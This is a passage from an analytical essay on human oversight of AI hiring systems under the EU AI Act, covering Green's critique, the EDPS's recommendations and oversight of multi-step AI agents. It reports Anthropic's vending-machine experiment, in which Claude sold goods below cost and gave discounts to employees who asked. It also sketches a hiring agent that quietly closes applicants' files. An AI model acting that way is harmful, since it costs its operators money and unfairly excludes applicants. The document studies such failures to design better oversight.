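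People higher up also blame those below them when a system fails. When Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system are more responsible than those who had to work with it.

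He wants institutions to justify the use of an algorithm before they rely on anyone to oversee it. His proposal has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for this decision. It considers whether the use is unacceptable in principle, how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It also provides evidence from experiments that people can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it.
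2. The public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without its approval.

Sterz and colleagues answer that critics should not dismiss oversight before anyone has said what makes it effective. They consider the evidence mixed, because operators in some studies caught errors. Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

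Newer evidence partly supports both sides. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) renew his critique and object to companies using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. However, the combination did better where the AI was not already superior to the people. Even a combination that does worse than the better of the two can improve on what an employer did before, so the average doesn't justify removing overseers everywhere.

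The AI Act partly answers the second flaw. Under Article 14(2), oversight deals especially with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate hiring system and rely on recruiters to correct its errors. But providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system first. The EDPS agrees with Green and recommends institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval, before deployment. A private employer has no equivalent of a city council to give that approval. It could consult workers' representatives, whom the EDPS wants to involve in hiring systems, but they don't represent the applicants.

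Green's argument about blame is the most useful part for an inspector. Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They warn against applying this definition directly to the law, but an inspector can still use it to decide what to ask first. If the recruiter had 30 seconds per application, the inspector should ask who set her schedule before asking why she missed an error.

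Green adds that even perfect overseers would make some unjust systems look more acceptable, for example by making police surveillance more accurate. This argument concerns which systems should exist, so testing overseers cannot settle it.

### Agents that act in many steps

So far the recruiter has had one output to judge for each applicant. An AI agent instead takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email and a calendar, with little human supervision. In the hiring case, an agent might read each application, ask applicants for missing documents, close the files of those who don't reply within 24 hours and arrange interviews with the rest. A nurse on night shifts who answers after 30 hours would lose her chance, even though each step looks reasonable and the agent never writes "reject".

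*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses Anthropic's experiments with an office vending machine to show how such failures build up. Anthropic had its model Claude choose the stock, set prices and try to make a profit. Claude found products that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. It lost money over the month, and no single output was responsible. Newer models and better oversight tools improved the results in Anthropic's offices. In the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console, so good results in one workplace may be a poor guide to results in another.

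Reviewing each action quickly becomes impractical. If the hiring agent takes 12 steps for each of 1,000 applicants, the recruiter has 12,000 actions to check, which would take 100 hours even at 30 seconds each. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 114 applicants will still be subject to at least one error.

Intervention may also come too late. A stop button cannot recall emails the agent has already sent. Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt in a safe state, but it is not obvious what a safe state is when the agent has invited half of the applicants and closed the files of some others. The provider should define it in advance. For instance, the software could reopen every file the agent closed that day.

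Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules fit agents poorly, because companies build agents to work largely without people. The Act is also based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch. A recruitment agent would still be high-risk because of its use, so its provider and deployer would have to apply Article 14 as best they can.

Baum and Laux propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets limits before the system acts. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. In the hiring case, the employer could allow the agent to read applications and propose interview times, but not to close a file, set a deadline or search for applicants online. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since an agent that misjudges an application may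 also misjudge whether it has reached a limit.

They count this as oversight, rather than just design, only if someone keeps checking how the system behaves and can revise the limits. Limits also cover only what somebody thought of. An employer that prohibits the agent from closing files may not foresee that it will offer some applicants only interview times at night. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, so limits set beforehand are probably not enough by themselves. The employer can also require the recruiter to approve the few actions that are hard to undo, but if these include 720 rejections, the recruiter is back to 96 hours of work.

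### When the oversight fails

The employer's next step depends on which check failed. If the recruiter lacks only time, the employer can narrow the system's use. She can properly review 90 rejections in 12 hours. The system produces that many from about 125 applications, so the employer could keep it for posts that attract no more applications than that. The employer could also stop using it for applicants with foreign diplomas, who account for 60 of the 720 rejections but 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

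If a recruiter reads carefully and still can't tell wrong rejections from right ones, more time will not help her. The employer should then consider replacing the model, perhaps with a scorecard whose points she can check and correct. The employer would have to test her again with the new system, because she may not catch more errors even if the model is easier to read.

Independent review is useful when the overseer has a conflict of interest, such as a bonus for filling posts quickly. The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle": a second person checks the first one's decision, or both decide separately without knowing the other's view. The separate form keeps the first judgement from influencing the second but costs more. If two recruiters each catch 60% of the wrong rejections, independently of each other, and either can override, 6 or 7 of the 40 wrong rejections remain,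 compared with 16 for one recruiter. The real number will be higher, because an error that is hard for one recruiter to spot is usually hard for the other. Needless overrides would also rise from 68 to as many as 129, and the hours spent on review would double.

Some systems should not be used at all. Green advises officials who trust an algorithm only if people regularly override it to improve it or stop using it. The EDPS would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of relying on people to limit the damage. Once Article 26(5) applies, an employer that has reason to think its system presents a risk within the meaning of the Act will have to suspend it.

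Before the employer in the hiring case stops using the system for good, it should find out how many suitable applicants its recruiters miss when they work alone. If they miss more than they do with the system, rejected applicants gain nothing from the change. The extra work is a weaker reason to keep the system. Reading all 1,000 applications and recording the reasons takes about 117 hours, and an employer without that much time would not have had time for proper oversight either, which would have taken 133 hours.
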